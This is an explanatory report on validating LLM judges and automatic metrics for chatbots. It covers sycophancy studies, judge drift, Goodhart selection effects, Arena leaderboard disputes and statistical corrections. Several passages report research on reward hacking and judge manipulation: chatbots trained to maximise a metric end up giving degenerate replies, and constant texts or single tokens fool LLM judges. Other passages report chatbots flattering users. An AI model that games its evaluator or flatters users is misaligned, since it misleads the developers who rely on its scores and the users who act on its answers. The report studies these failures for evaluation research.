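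Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It supported the user's initial leaning with 62% of the considerations it raised, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot. Yet on the tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those of people who had decided alone. The chatbot still supplied useful facts and some opposing arguments.

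Participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment on five-point scales. This fits Naveed and Fain's finding that neither sycophantic persona was more popular than the baseline. Ordinary chatbots may already flatter about as much as most users want. If so, developers will not necessarily win votes by adding flattery, but they may lose votes by reducing it.

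### Validating a description and validating a value judgement

Agreement with human raters is stronger evidence that a metric detects flattery than that it identifies which answer is better for the user. Raters who understand the definition of flattery can judge it by reading the conversation. Whether an answer is better for the user depends partly on what the user does next, which is not in the text.

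Conlon and Schwardmann used Claude Sonnet 4 to mark which considerations the chatbot raised in each of some 10,000 conversations, such as the risk of losing money or the wish to be generous. To validate the results, four research assistants answered the same questions about a sample of 160 conversations. The model's answers matched a person's on 79.0% of the considerations, while two people's answers matched on 72.9%.

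The comparison is reasonably fair, because both figures describe agreement with individuals rather than with a pooled label. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that these results would occur if the model were right 93% of the time and people 84%, though that calculation assumes mistakes are independent. The 79.0% is also less impressive than it looks. The research assistants marked only 31% of the considerations as present, so a judge that always answered "not raised" would have matched them 69% of the time.

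Broader descriptions were harder to rate. On a nine-point scale of flattery, the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with people's, compared with 0.22 between people. For how far the chatbot agreed with the user, the figures were 0.30 and 0.42, a difference that could be due to chance. More encouragingly, both the people and the model gave higher ratings on both scales to the chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic. The researchers had created the difference in instructions themselves, so they could check the ratings against it rather than against another rater's opinion.

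To judge whether an answer agrees *inappropriately*, a rater must know from outside the text whether the user is right, which is why Bhattacharjee and colleagues had their grader assess the user's claim before the chatbot's response. Raters can often learn this from experts or reference solutions. But those sources cannot show how the answer will affect the user, because one person may act on a flattering answer while another may discount the praise in the same answer and use the facts.

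Experts can be badly wrong about such effects. Conlon and Schwardmann described their experiment to 249 researchers and asked what would happen if the chatbot were sycophantic. 82.3% expected it to drive people with opposite leanings further apart. In the experiment, the ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of such people closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and making it more sycophantic removed most of this effect. An LLM judge that agreed perfectly with the majority of the researchers would have made the same wrong prediction.

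To find out whether a version of a chatbot benefits its users, a developer has to randomly assign people to different versions and measure how they fare, using a measure that doesn't depend on whether they liked the answers. Two such measures are performance on unseen data, used in the study of novices, and distance from the correct answer, used in the study of decisions. If another LLM scores the outcome, as with the emails, the developer must validate those scores separately.

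Choosing which outcome to measure is a value judgement. Willingness to repair a relationship is a good result after a petty quarrel but may be a bad one after abuse. Researchers have to state which outcome they count as a benefit and defend that choice, because they cannot derive it from an agreement rate.

Developers can still use a metric validated as a description of chatbot behavior before they have evidence about outcomes. In April 2025, OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy. A metric that people had confirmed as a measure of flattery could have shown that the update broke this rule, however popular the update was in A/B tests. But developers could not have used it to determine how much harm the flattery did, or how much warmth OpenAI could keep without causing harm.

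## Whether a validated metric stays valid in new conditions

A validation study covers one set of answers, from the chatbots and users that the researchers had at the time. Premise 3 of the validation argument is that those answers resemble the ones developers will score later. Chatbots, users and products all change, so this premise can become false even if nobody tries to raise a score. Premise 4 is that the metric will still agree with people's judgments when developers choose or train chatbots to score highly on it.

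### Newer chatbots

Some developers train a judge on examples of good and bad answers. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested what happens to such judges when chatbots improve. They used difficult mathematics problems with known solutions and split nine open models into two groups. The weaker models, mostly older or smaller, solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. They then trained judges to pick the correct answer from pairs of one correct and one wrong answer written by the same model.

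Every judge trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers. Part of the drop may be because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. But retraining on the stronger models' answers always helped, by up to 7.6 percentage points, so the drop was also partly due to unfamiliar answers. The retrained judges lost little or nothing on the older answers. Nearly all judges also did worse on problems they had not met in training. These results concern correctness, not votes, and a general-purpose LLM judge without such training may handle new answers better.

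Rankings from automatic benchmarks have become less accurate too. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) compared several benchmarks with Arena's ranking of 23 models, and all of them matched it less closely than their makers had reported at release. According to the paper, this is probably because the newer models are stronger. They may also be closer in quality, which Gao and colleagues found makes chatbots harder to rank. A developer therefore cannot assume that the correlation reported at a benchmark's release still holds.

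### New languages and groups of users

Boughorbel and Hawasly (2023) tested chatbots in Arabic using translated MT-Bench questions and an LLM judge, but their evidence that the judge was reliable came from the English version. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found this to be a common problem in its review of 33 papers that used LLM judges in several languages or in a low-resource language, meaning one with little data for training models.

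In 23 of the papers, researchers compared the judge with people or with known answers in at least one language. In two others they checked only whether the judge was consistent, and in eight they did not check it. Three of those eight papers used judges in low-resource languages. One of the three used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and cited earlier work on its language coverage instead of testing the model.

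Even the 23 papers that checked a metric against human ratings did not always do so in every language the metric was meant for. Mendonca and colleagues (2024) built a judge for conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English, the language in which LLM judges have already been tested most.

The review also cites evidence that judges are less reliable in low-resource languages. Watts and colleagues (2024) found that judges agreed with people less when they scored single answers, particularly in Bengali and Odia. Hada and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 tended to give high scores when people disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and those that don't use the Latin alphabet. A developer who relied on such scores could conclude that a chatbot works well in the languages where it most needs improvement.

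People who share a language may still ask for different things. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of questions referred to *Star Trek* and none to Chaucer. A judge that agrees with Arena's voters has therefore had little testing on the questions a literature teacher might ask. Arena's users also change. The share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so even a study of Arena's own users can go out of date.

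Different groups may also want different answers to the same question. For example, Arena's voters favoured agreeable answers to invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators did not. The multilingual review therefore recommends that researchers state which population their raters represent, including the raters' language skills and subject knowledge.

### The same model in a different product

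Researchers usually collect answers through an API, a connection that lets a program send prompts directly to a model. Most people use a website or an app, where the company may add hidden instructions, let the model search the web, filter its replies or send a question to a different version of the model.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured how benchmark scores differed between the API and the website for seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They sent identical prompts from nine benchmarks to both within seconds of each other, and repeated this five times. They turned off personalisation and, where they could, web search.

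On average, the systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The order of the seven systems also changed. The Spearman correlation between their API ranking and their website ranking averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks, but it depended heavily on how far apart the scores were:

| Benchmark | Range of scores | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | about 92% to 96% | 0.11 |
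| AA-Omniscience, factual knowledge | about 12% to 63% | 0.96 |

A change of two or three points can reorder systems that all score between 92% and 96%, but it hardly matters when scores are 50 points apart. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%).

The largest gap between API and website scores for any system was on a sycophancy test that counts how often a chatbot takes the user's side in both versions of a quarrel. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API than on the website. If the developer had tested only API answers, even a metric that detected sycophancy perfectly would have understated how sycophantic the chatbot was on the website.

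Wang and colleagues added the chatbots' hidden instructions to the API prompts for the five systems whose instructions had circulated publicly, but the average size of the gap between the website and the API fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The cause remains unknown because the companies do not disclose whether the website and the API run exactly the same model.

The study shows that answers from the website and the API can differ enough to change a ranking. Most of these benchmarks have fixed answers, so it does not show that LLM judges agree with people less on website answers. A company can avoid the problem by validating its metric on answers from the finished product. Outside researchers often have access only to the API, so their results apply only to the API until someone has also checked the product.

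### Choosing the highest score

Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. One reason is simple selection. Suppose that

score = true quality + error

and that the error is zero on average. Among candidates picked at random, the errors cancel out. But the candidate with the highest score probably got there partly through a large positive error, so its score probably overstates its quality.

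Suppose a developer can produce many versions of a chatbot, whose true quality averages 70 points with a standard deviation of 3, and the metric's errors have a standard deviation of 4. If quality and errors are independent and both follow a bell curve, the scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 70 + 1.54 × 5 = 77.7. Quality accounts for 9/25, or 36%, of the variation in scores, so on average only 36% of that 7.7-point lead reflects higher quality.

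| Versions tried | Average top score | True quality of that version | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 77.7 | 72.8 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 82.5 | 74.5 | 8.0 |

Selection still helps here, because the chosen version is better than an average one. But its score overstates its quality, which makes comparisons with other chatbots misleading. If a competitor submits a single chatbot with a true quality of 74, it will score 74 on average and rank below the version chosen from the ten, which scores 77.7 but has a true quality of only 72.8.

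If a metric makes rare but very large errors, choosing the highest-scoring answer can make the result worse. Suppose one in 1,000 possible answers is nonsense that the metric gives a perfect score. A validation study with 200 answers has an 82% chance of including no such answers (0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.82), so the metric may look excellent. A training process that tries 10,000 answers will produce about ten of them, and it will reinforce them because they score highest.

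### Poor answers with excellent scores

Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) produced such answers in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*. Using three collections of conversations, they trained the chatbot Blenderbot to score as high as possible on each of six metrics that predate LLM judges. The chatbot usually ended up either giving one fixed reply to everything, copying the other speaker's words, or filling in a template. With one metric, MAUDE, it answered every everyday conversation by saying it hoped things worked out and asking what kind of car the person had bought.

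MAUDE gave that reply an average score of 0.985, compared with 0.898 for replies written by people. Its correlation with human ratings on these conversations was only 0.21, but a version of another metric, USR, had the same problem with a correlation of 0.56. It gave copied text 0.998 and human replies 0.928. In most cases, the poor replies outscored the human ones. These replies resulted from training for a high score, not from a deliberate attempt to fool the metrics.

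LLM judges can fail in a similar way, as Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, showed with a deliberate attack. They submitted a program that returned the same text whatever the question. The text answered nothing, but it confused the judge about what it was comparing. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the program beat or matched the best real chatbots on three leading benchmarks:

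| Benchmark | Constant text | Best verified chatbot at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate corrected for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The researchers developed the text without using the benchmarks' own questions, so keeping the questions secret would not have prevented the result. Cruder texts containing only self-praise or a request for a high rating won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval.

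The judge could be fooled even though it agreed well with people. On an earlier set of human votes, Llama-3-70B agreed with the majority 68.8% of the time, compared with 65.7% for human raters. Yet when it judged AlpacaEval responses, the constant text won 95.1% of the time after the length correction, while a real chatbot, GPT-3.5 Turbo, won 30.5%. The human votes could not have revealed this weakness because they covered only genuine attempts to answer.

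Zheng, Pang and colleagues also tested two defences. The first kept the exact wording of the judge's instructions secret and published only paraphrases. A text developed with the paraphrases still won 92.1% of the time when Llama-3-8B judged it using the original wording. The second rejected text to which a language model assigns low probability, but a version of the constant text with a win rate of 76.8% passed this filter.

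The problem persisted in later models. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested whether judges would accept almost empty answers as correct. It reports that GPT-4o accepted a lone punctuation mark in up to 35% of cases, and two large open models accepted a stock opening phrase in 60% to 90%. Judges that the researchers had trained to reject such answers accepted them much less often. This is progress against known tricks, but it does not establish that the same judges would resist a new one.

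A developer who reads a few answers will notice if a chatbot always says the same thing. It is much harder to notice answers that look normal but exploit a milder weakness in the metric, such as a tendency to score confident wording higher. Ordinary training can produce such answers even when no one intends to cheat.

### Developers can optimise for human votes too

People would not often vote for meaningless text, but developers can still select chatbots by the votes they win. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues examined about two million Arena votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies tested several unreleased versions under anonymous names and published only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

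The paper simulates how much a company could gain by publishing only its best version, but it gives inconsistent figures, about 100 rating points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 for 20 versions in another. Arena replied that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. Arena estimates the inflation at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes arrive.

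Arena's figure is plausible if chance in the votes is the only source of error. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6.3 points. If 50 identical versions were each rated this way, the highest rating would be too high by an average of 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points. With fewer votes, the excess would be larger.

Singh, Nan and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly objected that the margins of error overlap, so the votes show no real difference. But the criticism still stands, because a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from this kind of chance difference.

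New votes remove the effect of luck, but not the effect of a lasting preference for something other than quality. If one of 27 versions wins because it is more flattering, it will keep winning. Arena considers it good that private tests help companies find their best models, and it is, provided that the votes measure what the company's users need. Users may like a version that does not serve them, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

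Companies can also train on data from Arena. Singh, Nan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. The data are useful partly because prompts recur. In the researchers' sample, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To see how much such data could help, they trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena data:

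| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper reports that the win rate rose by 112%, but scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not improve. Arena pointed out that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and an LLM judge, so the experiment did not measure the effect on human votes. The flat MMLU scores are weak evidence that the model only learned to suit the benchmark, since practice in answering chat questions could make a model more helpful without teaching it new facts. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need people to compare the three copies on prompts from outside Arena.

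Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and Arena was defending its product. Arena denied favouring large companies. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a score that includes votes from before a model's release is marked as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Arena also keeps a public list of models it has retired from comparisons, as the researchers had asked. But it has not adopted their proposals to publish every private result and to limit private versions to, for example, three at a time. Developers may still test several versions, withdraw them and receive the conversations to help improve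 their models. The new rules therefore address scores inflated by luck, but not unequal access to data or selection for voters' tastes.

### When to validate again

A new version of the judge is the easiest change to check, because the developer can run it on answers that people have already judged and compare the results with the old judge's. This check is necessary even when both versions come from the same company, since Han and Kim found that Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the voters' ranking better than Claude Opus 5.5 did. It matters even more when a developer switches to a smaller model to save money because, as Tiwari points out, studies of highly capable judges do not establish that smaller ones running on a developer's own computers are reliable. A new prompt for the judge needs the same check.

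A new generation of chatbots requires new human judgements, because the old sample contains none of their answers. For a new language or group of users, the raters must belong to that group or know its needs well, and the prompts should resemble those its members would write. If the chatbot moves to a new product, the answers should come from that product, with its usual instructions and tools in place.

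A metric used to train or select chatbots needs repeated checks, because each round of training changes the answers. Suppose the metric gives successive versions win rates of 60% and 75% against the original chatbot, while people give them 58% and 57%. The first round probably improved the chatbot, but the second mostly raised its score. The developer should then stop using the metric as a target and read the highest-scoring answers, where the metric's errors are most likely to have collected. If human judgements help decide which version to keep, the developer also needs a fresh set of judgements to estimate how good that version is, because choosing the winner by votes inflates its result too.

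## How many human judgements a validation needs, and how they can correct a metric

A developer who revalidates a metric for every new judge, chatbot and product needs to know the minimum number of human judgements required. This minimum depends on the decision the metric has to support.

### From the decision to the sample size

Suppose a team will use an LLM judge only if it agrees with people on at least 80% of comparisons. The judge matches people on 85 of 100 independent pairs of answers. The 95% margin of error is

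1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/100) = 0.07

so the true rate could be anywhere from 78% to 92%, and the team cannot tell whether the judge meets its standard. With 200 pairs the margin falls to 5 points, which is just enough. Halving the margin always takes four times as many pairs.

Other decisions need larger samples. Suppose two judges agree with people on 85% and 82% of the same pairs, and exactly one of the two agrees with people on 15% of the pairs. The team needs about 640 pairs to be confident that the first judge is better. If the team uses only human votes, it needs about 1,070 of them, excluding ties, to show that a new chatbot with a 53% win rate beats the old one.

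The formula for the margin is unreliable in small samples. If a judge matches people on 24 of 25 pairs, the formula gives a range from 88% to 104%. The Wilson interval, an alternative that cannot exceed 100%, runs from 80% to 99%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many methods in simulations and recommends Wilson's for yes-or-no scores. For samples under 100, Arawjo advises against the popular bootstrap, which estimates the margin by resampling the data, because its intervals were too narrow in nearly every case.

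All these figures assume independent pairs, and many votes on a few prompts are not independent. If a judge misreads a prompt, it will probably disagree with most of the people who voted on it. Suppose 50 people vote on each of 20 prompts. The intraclass correlation, c, measures how alike the results for one prompt are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). With k votes per prompt and a c of 0.1, the 1,000 votes are worth

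votes / (1 + (k − 1) × c) = 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.1) = 169

independent ones, and the margin of error is 5 points instead of 2. One vote on each of 1,000 prompts would give a more precise agreement rate.

A human baseline needs at least two votes on the same item. If only 20 of 200 pairs have a second vote and people agree on 81% of those, the baseline's margin of error is 17 percentage points, too wide to show whether the judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. When raters rarely share items, *AltRA-Test* can still compare an LLM with them. Its developers recommend it only if chance-corrected agreement among people is at least 0.2, because an LLM whose labels carry no information can pass the test when people agree very little.

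The number of raters matters too, because a thousand labels from three doctors mainly show how well a judge matches those three doctors. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found a median of three expert validators across 49 studies, 13 of which had none. Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*, describe an acute shortage of experts who can assess programs in COBOL and other old languages, and warn that companies may use unchecked judges to approve the output of other models.

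### Where to place the labels

A random sample of everyday prompts gives an unbiased agreement rate, but most of its cases may be easy. Suppose 10% of pairs are hard, and the judge again agrees with people on 97% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones. A random sample of 200 pairs contains about 20 hard ones, so the estimate of agreement on hard pairs has a margin of error of 21 points. If the researcher instead picks 100 easy and 100 hard pairs, that margin falls to 10 points.

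This is stratified sampling. Researchers can stratify by difficulty, by category of prompt and by chatbot, but they must then reweight the results. The judge's raw agreement rate in the stratified sample is 78.5%, while the rate for everyday prompts is

0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 60% = 93.3%

*Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, used a stratified sample in this way and warns that its unweighted figure does not estimate agreement on the full test set.

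*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, compared an LLM judge's labels with human ones. An expert labelled 320 responses spread across models, tasks, subjects and kinds of disagreement, and a second person labelled some of them. Where the two people agreed, the judge usually matched them on 84% to 96% of responses. It matched them on only 44.9% when choosing among four options for what had happened to the chatbot's original claim, but on 85.2% when the researchers merged the options into keeping or dropping the claim. The judge's labels could therefore support a statement about how often chatbots back down, but not a finer one about how they do it.

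Finding rare cases by random sampling takes many labels. In the grammar test that Tang and Qu studied, people disputed 5.5% of the English items, so finding 100 disputed items would mean labelling about 1,800. Labelling only the items that the metric flags takes less work but misses too many disputed ones, since a panel of three LLMs flagged just 1.7% of the items. Tang and Qu also compared seven LLM checks with people at finding disputed English items without false alarms. Six did worse than a single person, and the best matched one person but not a panel of three.

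Another shortcut is to have people label only the items on which two LLM judges disagree. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), which tests models on riddles from many cultures, people also found those items harder to score. But the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, and labelling only the disagreements would miss those. A validation therefore also needs some human labels for items on which the judges agree, though it can use fewer there.

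People should also check the same output that the developer will use. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, annotators checked verdicts the judge had made on one fact at a time, but the main results came from a judge that scored facts in batches. The validation covers the batch scores only if batching doesn't change the verdicts.

### Claims about whole conversations

A sample that suits single answers may not suit a claim about how conversations develop. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested the common belief that online discussions become more toxic as replies get deeper. In 1.25 million news comments, crowd raters' labels showed the share of toxic comments falling by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply, while Claude Haiku 5.5's labels showed it rising by 0.93 points.

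Haiku tended to misread "you" as hostile. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. Single human raters flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Deeper replies address someone more often, so Haiku wrongly flagged more of them. When the researchers rewrote "you" in the third person, the false rise in toxicity with reply depth shrank by about two-thirds.

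Yue and Vance prove that a high agreement rate on single comments cannot rule out such an error. A labeller that flags as many comments as the crowd does and reaches a kappa of 0.9 could still report any trend from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level, depending on where its remaining errors fall. The textbook correction for a labeller's overall error rates made the error worse, raising Haiku's trend to +2.02 points, because it assumes that errors are equally common at every depth.

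Haiku did not over-flag "you" in dialogues with chatbots, so this bias may not affect chatbot evaluation. The proof still matters for similar claims, for example that a chatbot becomes more sycophantic as a conversation goes on. To test that claim, a researcher needs human labels from both early and late turns.

Yue and Vance's remedy is to choose comments for human labelling with known probabilities, favouring those that affect the trend most and are hardest to predict. With this method, a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend. Uniform random samples can fail here because trends by thread length depend heavily on the few comments in short threads, which a small random sample rarely includes. In simulated audits, the 95% intervals from one standard method that uses uniform samples contained the true value as little as 55% of the time.

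### Using people to correct the metric

Even with a well-placed validation sample, the developer still has to decide whether the metric's errors are small enough to ignore, and the agreement rate is a poor guide to this. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, point out that a judge with 85% agreement could overrate one chatbot by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Without further assumptions, it can therefore reliably rank only chatbots more than 30 points apart. To reliably rank chatbots 2 points apart, it would need more than 99% agreement on each.

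That is the worst case, but ordinary biases can also produce false findings. Arawjo simulated studies in which two systems were equally good and counted how often a statistical test on the judge's raw scores found a difference anyway. For ratings on a five-point scale, false findings were most frequent when agreement, by several common measures, was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range conventionally called "almost perfect". False findings returned to the normal rate only when agreement was above 0.99. This is probably because even a slight bias becomes statistically significant when the judge makes little random error. For yes-or-no scores, higher kappas reduced the problem but did not remove it.

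Instead of assuming that the bias is small, researchers can measure it on a labelled subset and subtract it. Statisticians call one version of this prediction-powered inference:

corrected score = average metric score on the unlabelled items + average of (human score − metric score) on the labelled items

Suppose an LLM judge compares chatbots A and B on 2,000 prompts and picks A on 62% of them. The developer also draws 200 other prompts at random from the same source and has both people and the judge compare the answers. A win for A counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The results are:

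| | People chose A | People chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chose A | 96 | 26 |
| Judge chose B | 10 | 68 |

The judge agrees with people on 164 of the 200 prompts, or 82%. But it picks A on 122 of them (61%), and people do so on only 106 (53%). On average, the human score is therefore 8 points lower, and

corrected win rate = 62% − 8% = 54%

The corrected win rate has a margin of error of about 6 points, so A may not be better. The judge's uncorrected result had a margin of error of only 2 points, which made it look like a clear win for A.

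On average, the correction gives the result that people would have given on all the prompts, because the metric's expected score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels out. This holds for any metric, however poor. It does require that:

- the labelled prompts are a random sample from the same source as the others
- the metric runs in the same way on both sets
- the developer has not tuned the metric on the labelled prompts.

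People should also vote without seeing the metric's verdict, because it may influence them. If the developer labels only hard prompts, and the judge favours A mostly on those, the correction will subtract too much. A stratified sample works if the developer knows each item's chance of selection and gives more weight to items that were less likely to be chosen.

### How many labels a correction saves

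A poor metric adds noise, so the developer should give it less weight. The weighted version starts from the human result and adjusts it:

corrected score = human average + λ × (metric average on unlabelled items − metric average on labelled items)

With λ = 1 this is the same as the earlier formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the metric. In the example, the judge picked A on 62% of the unlabelled prompts and 61% of the labelled ones, which suggests that the labelled prompts happened to be slightly unfavourable to A. The best weight is

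λ = r × (s_h/s_m) / (1 + n/N)

where r is the correlation between the metric's and people's scores on single items, s_h and s_m are the standard deviations of the human and metric scores, n is the number of labelled items and N the number of unlabelled ones. Here r is 0.64 and λ is 0.6, so A's win rate is 53% + 0.6 × 1%, or 53.6%. Its margin is 5.5 points, compared with 6.9 for the 200 human votes alone. The judge has made those 200 votes worth about 320.

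In general,

variance with correction = variance with people alone × (1 − r²/(1 + n/N))

If unlabelled items far outnumber labelled ones, n/N is close to zero and the last factor is approximately 1 − r². The metric explains a share r² of the variation in people's scores, and its average is known almost exactly, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the variation it doesn't explain. With r = 0.7, the variance of the estimate falls to 51% of the human-only value, so about half as many labels give the same precision.

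For side-by-side votes without ties, r follows directly from the agreement rate if people and the metric each choose either chatbot half the time:

| Agreement rate | r | Labels still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.3 | 91% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 75% |
| 85% | 0.7 | 51% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 19% |

An agreement rate of 85%, which developers often treat as a reason to stop asking people, thus justifies asking about half as many.

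Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses this to plan a study. Suppose a developer wants the precision of 200 human ratings and a pilot study gives an r² of 0.7. If an LLM rates 2,000 items, 65 human ratings are enough. Rating more items with the LLM helps little, since at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 human ratings are still needed. The plan depends on the pilot's estimate of r², however. If r² is really 0.5, the 65 ratings give only the precision of about 126 human ratings, so Kim recommends planning with a cautiously low r².

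Kim also shows how to divide human ratings between two equal groups of items, one with an r² of 0.8 and the other with 0.3. The best division needs 94 ratings, 61 of them in the group where the LLM predicts people poorly. Sampling both groups at the same rate would need about 101, and a bad division needs 195. In Kim's examples, stratifying saved at most 12.9% of human ratings compared with a uniform rate, and barely 2% when the groups were more alike. The stronger reason to stratify is to find out where a metric fails. Unell, Dullerud and colleagues found in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* that choosing items from clusters of similar ones reduced the error in their estimate of how well a judge agrees with people.

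### Savings in practice

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, applied the correction to automatic summaries and answers to questions, using older metrics such as word overlap. It reduced the number of human judgements needed by only 7% to 13%. For one question-answering system, the correlation between a word-overlap metric and people's judgements of single answers was 0.31, which by the formula above gives a reduction of about 10%.

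Better metrics alone would not have solved the problem, because people disagreed so much. Chaganty and colleagues calculate how many times more each human judgement is worth with the correction:

(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

Here ρ is the metric's correlation with the average opinion of many people, and γ is the ratio of the variation between raters of the same item to the variation between items. For the overall quality of summaries, γ was 1.00, so even a metric that predicted average opinion perfectly would only have halved the number of judgements needed. When raters corrected the summaries instead of scoring them, and quality was measured by the number of corrections, γ fell to 0.36. A perfect metric would then have reduced the number of judgements needed by a factor of 3.8. But a corrected summary cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a set of scores, and the number of corrections does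 not measure quite the same thing as a score.

The same limit applies to MT-Bench. If its labellers make mistakes independently, their agreement rate implies that each is right about 89% of the time. Even a judge that always picked the better answer would then match a single vote only about 89% of the time. If wins were evenly split, using that judge would reduce the number of labels needed by about 62%.

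Deriu and colleagues corrected win, tie and loss verdicts instead of numerical scores. From the comparisons labelled by people, they estimated how often the metric gives each verdict when people prefer A, prefer B or see no difference. They then estimated the win rates that best fit both the human and the automatic verdicts, allowing for uncertainty in the metric's error rates. They collected human judgements in batches and stopped for a pair of chatbots once there was a clear winner.

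With the five chatbot metrics, this procedure needed 49% to 53% of the original human votes. Most of the saving came from stopping early on easy pairs, since the same procedure needed only 59% without any metric. The metrics' error rates also differed between pairs of chatbots, so the researchers had to estimate them separately for each pair. A correction estimated on last year's chatbots may therefore be wrong for this year's.

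LLM judges are better predictors than those metrics, but Dorner and colleagues prove a limit for them as well. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge recognises 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. It rejects 9 of the 10 wrong answers but also 9 of the 90 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. Here r² is about 0.39, so each human label combined with the judge's scores is worth at most 1.64 labels used alone. If a judge agrees with the correct labels no more often than the chatbot answers correctly, that figure can never exceed two, no matter how many answers the judge scores.

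The limit matters most for the newest chatbots, which may be at least as good as any available judge. It doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering, or when a strong judge assesses a weak chatbot. In the experiments by Dorner and colleagues, GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench nearly doubled the value of expert votes for some chatbots, but never fully doubled it. On MMLU, judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts passed the limit only with Llama 2 7B, by far the weakest model. These models all date from 2024 or earlier. Stronger judges save more human judgements on older chatbots, but they don't remove the limit for chatbots that have improved just as much, because it depends on how the judge compares with the chatbot.

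Recent work finds similar savings in human labels. In Arawjo's simulations, a judge with an r² of 0.4 made each human label as informative as about 1.5 labels without the judge. Arawjo considers a judge worth using if its r² is at least about 0.4 and too poor if it is below 0.2. He also sets a minimum of 15 human labels. If votes are evenly split, an r² of 0.4 corresponds to 82% agreement and 0.2 to 72%.

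A correction can be valuable even when it saves few labels, because it removes errors that remain when more judges are added. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project page from a centre at the National University of Singapore, compares ways of combining 14 LLM judges that accepted too many invalid outputs. The largest error was 14.8% with a majority vote and 2.8% with a rule that counted an output as invalid if at least four judges did. A statistical correction based on five sets of human labels, which took about 200 hours of work, reduced it to 1.2%.

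### Errors in the human votes

The correction brings a metric's result into line with people's votes, including any mistakes in them. Suppose chatbots A and B are equally accurate but A is more flattering, and voters choose A 56% of the time. A developer who wants to know which is more accurate will get a corrected figure of about 56% for A, however many votes people cast.

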